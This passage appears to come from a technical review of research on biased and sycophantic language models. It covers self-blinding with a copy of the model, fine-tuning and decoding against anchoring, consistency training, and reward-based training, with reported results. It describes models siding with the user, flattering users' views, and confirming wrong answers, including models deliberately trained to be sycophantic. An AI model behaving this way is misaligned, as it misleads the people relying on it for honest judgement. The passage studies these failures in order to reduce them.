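Some prompts mix the biasing detail with information the model needs. For example, a user who describes a quarrel with a roommate also reveals which side they are on. For such cases, Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models a tool that sends a prompt to a copy of the same model that has no access to the conversation. The first model can send the copy a version of the question without the biasing detail, then read the copy's answer before giving its own.

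They tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the models' answers were from their answers to the blinded version, measured as the average absolute difference in the log odds of "yes".

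| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Full case, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Full case, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Full case, asked what it would decide without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full case, then a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All four attempts to make the models ignore the information moved their answers further from the blinded ones, although differences between racial and gender groups mostly shrank. Some of the movement may come from the added wording rather than a failure to ignore the information, and adding the same instructions to the blinded cases would show how much. The last row is the most relevant to withholding because it shows that a clean copy of the case is not enough while the original is still in the conversation.

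Christian and Mazor got better results by putting a blinded copy's answer in the conversation. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given only the full case, and the models no longer significantly favoured any group.

The second test used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and only which account belonged to the user varied. Presenting a party as the user raised the log odds of siding with that party by 16.10 in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94.

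When shown the blinded copy's answer, both models became much less sycophantic, but not neutral. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it did not. Qwen showed a similar gap, 94 against 89 percent, although its reported overall rate of 85 percent is impossible if both of those figures are right. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation, which requires no intention, is that the model still had the user's identity in its prompt and responded to both that and the copy's answer. If the copy's answer adds about 1.4 to the log odds of the side it names, and being the user adds about 0.2, the model would adopt the copy's answer 83 percent of the time when it favours the user and 77 percent when it does not.

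The remedy is to use the copy's answer directly instead of returning it to a model that has seen the biasing detail. Christian and Mazor suggest a variant where the redacted text replaces the conversation and the model continues from there.

Models also cannot yet be relied on to do the redaction themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent, but 78 percent of Qwen's requests and 33 percent of GPT-4.1's still contained gendered pronouns. In the disputes, the models rarely used the tool and often left out information the copy needed, so Christian and Mazor wrote the blinded prompts for the main results. Each extra call also adds cost and delay. Their experiments did not include numerical anchors or majorities, but a copy that never receives a number or a list of votes cannot respond to it either.

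### Using a reliable verdict afterwards

Withholding an earlier judgement is a mistake if nobody uses it later. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy. Developers can keep this benefit by asking for a fresh judgement first, then combining it with the earlier one by calculation.

Suppose a message is either compliant or prohibited. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time has labelled it prohibited. A model that has not seen the label gives "compliant" a probability of 80 percent, and its probabilities are well calibrated, so such answers are right 80 percent of the time. If the two make errors independently, Bayes' rule gives:

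odds of prohibited = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.25

There is therefore a 69 percent probability that the message is prohibited, and using the model's judgement alone would give the wrong label more often than not. If the model had been 95 percent sure that the message was compliant, the odds that it was prohibited would be (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 9, or 0.47, and "compliant" would remain the better answer.

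The weighted average used for estimates can also combine scores. If an earlier score of 2.5 has a typical error of 0.5 and a fresh score of 4.0 has a typical error of 1.0, the earlier score gets a weight of 0.8 and the combined score is 2.8. This makes sense only if both scores are for the same text, which is no longer true if the text was revised after the earlier score.

Developers need some items with known answers to measure these accuracies. They can then choose how much the earlier verdict counts, whereas nobody chooses its weight when a model sees the verdict in its prompt. They can also change the weight when the reviewer improves or gets worse.

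### Fine-tuning and decoding against stray numbers

Withholding the earlier judgement is impractical when users write it themselves or when the same text contains facts the model needs, so researchers have tried training models to disregard it. Huang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a small set of conversations without anchoring. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7 to 33.3 percent for Llama and from 40.0 to 37.0 percent for Qwen.

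These totals understate any effect because the questions used for training kept their original results, so only the remaining questions could improve. But the changes are also small. Neither model improved on the two-step questions. On the slot-machine questions, the number of anchored questions fell from 14 to 11 out of 40 for Qwen. Llama's percentages are consistent with a drop from 11 anchored questions out of 38 usable ones to 9 out of 36, so its whole improvement could be two anchored questions that no longer produced enough usable answers.

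They also tried DoLa, a decoding method that changes how the model picks each token and requires no further training. DoLa compares an early layer's prediction with the final layer's and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. If anchoring happens mainly in early layers, as Huang and colleagues believe, DoLa should reduce it. The next table gives the percentage of anchored questions for two choices of early layers.

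| Decoding | Llama, two-step | Llama, slot machine | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

The average anchoring index on the two-step questions fell slightly in every case, but Llama did worse on the slot-machine questions. One would expect this if the anchor's influence has already spread to later layers by the time the model answers. None of these tests included a useful number, so they cannot show whether either method also makes a model ignore useful numbers.

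### Training a model to answer both prompts alike

Consistency training applies the idea of a control condition to training. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

1. Ask the model a plain question and save its answer, including any reasoning.
2. Add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests one of the options, chosen at random.
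3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

The method needs no answer key, because the model's own answer to the plain question is the target. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs and mixed in 10,000 ordinary requests so that the model would keep following instructions. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt was biased towards it. For suggested answers, training reduced this increase from 23 to 3 percentage points. Training on the same kind of saved answers without suggestions reduced it to 16, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the suggestions.

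The training carried over unevenly to other kinds of influence. The model changed its answer after "Are you sure?" 17 percent of the time, down from 50 percent. The effect of a wrong answer presented as the model's own fell only from 33 to 25 points, and the effect of a wrong argument fell only from 67 to 59. Learning to disregard "I think the answer is B" evidently did not teach the model to check an argument for B.

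Chua and colleagues chose the suggestions at random because, if the user always suggested a wrong option, a model could do well in training by ruling out whatever the user named. It would then reject correct suggestions too. Random suggestions avoid this, but they still teach the model that a suggestion carries no information. At best, the trained model gives the same answers with and without the suggestion, which by Bayes' rule is correct only when the user is no more reliable than chance. Chua and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so they could not have seen the accuracy lost by ignoring correct ones.

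*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares this method with one that trains the model to have nearly the same hidden states for both prompts at the tokens that follow the suggestion. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each of five models avoided a user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching hidden states |
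|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Even a model that ignored the user would score below 100, because some of its own mistakes would match the suggested option. Accuracy without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points. The source of the saved answers mattered much more. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 percent and made it more sycophantic.

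Irpan and colleagues warn that their models may learn to ignore too much, but they too tested only wrong suggestions, and their training pairs contained only wrong ones. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) use a similar setup for sycophancy training in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. A copy of the model given the plain question acts as the teacher for a copy given the same question with a wrong suggestion.

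Consistency training also relies on the model behaving well to begin with. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. The users' answers were always right in training, but the models went on to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then made these models more sycophantic, and the increase was significant for the method that matches hidden states.

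### Right suggestions lose their influence too

In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the missing test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training on the same 1,213 questions. Two were the methods that Irpan and colleagues compared. The third matches the model's attention patterns, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested option equally often with and without the suggestion.

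They then took questions that a model answered wrongly by itself both before and after training, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, but none of the four methods taught them to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The drop for right suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

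They may not have been able to learn this from suggestions that came without reasons. The training data also gave the models no grounds to trust the user, whose suggestion was right on only 239 of the questions, or 20 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. Learning to disregard the user was therefore correct for this data, but it becomes a mistake with users who know more.

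Gupta and colleagues also tried training toward a more sensible target. In one version, they shifted the saved answers toward the suggested option as if the user were right 80 percent of the time. In another, they used the answer key to keep right answers, correct wrong answers where the suggestion was right, and drop the remaining questions. Both versions mainly weakened the training's overall effect. In Gemma, right suggestions lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones in the first version and 1.06 times as much in the second, compared with 1.26 times under the ordinary method.

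The trained resistance also depends on where the suggestion appears. Every training suggestion came before the question, and the resistance faded when the suggestion came after the answer options. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, the methods that match hidden states or attention removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Spreading the training suggestions over four positions improved resistance to suggestions at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit for those at the beginning.

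The change seems to be so shallow because training weakens the mechanism that carries suggestions to the answer without removing it. In the original models, this mechanism consists of a few attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads in the trained models to their values from the plain prompt, 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training disappeared.

Other remedies for sycophancy have the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user, and in open-weight models they also adjusted the hidden states directly. These changes made the models less likely to follow not only the user but also experts, textbooks and tools. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones). Comparing each model with itself rules out that the resistant models were just more confident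 from the start.

Shapira and colleagues then identified the few weights that most supported sycophancy in open-weight models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell significantly and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. This fits the drop in rational updating that Ma and colleagues found after training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure. If sycophancy and accepting corrections depend on the same weights, reducing one will usually reduce the other, unless the training rewards the model for telling them apart.

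### Rewarding the right answer

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for a correct final answer, whether or not it agrees with an earlier one. The model then gains by following right suggestions and resisting wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which the suggestion was right half the time and the model was rewarded for a correct answer either way. The trained models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

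The share of suggestions that are right still determines what a model should learn. A user who is right half the time provides no information on a two-option question but a good deal on a four-option one. Training that varies the user's accuracy and states it in the prompt would reward a model for taking that accuracy into account. Training with a fixed share of right suggestions, or with random suggestions, cannot do this.

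*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) applies this kind of reward to groups. Its benchmark, KAIROS, varies how much reason the model has to trust its peers, what the peers do, and how confident the model is. It covers both accepting peers' errors and failing to use their help. The study compared prompts, fine-tuning on examples, and several forms of reinforcement learning. A simple reward for correct answers, with no limits on the model's reasoning, gave the highest model accuracy in the presence of peers but reduced relative robustness.

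Those two results can occur together. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60 percent alone and 57 percent among peers before training, and 75 and 69 percent afterwards. The drop in accuracy among peers doubles from 3 points to 6, but the trained model is more accurate among peers than the untrained model was alone. A developer who chose the version with the smaller drop would therefore choose the less accurate one.
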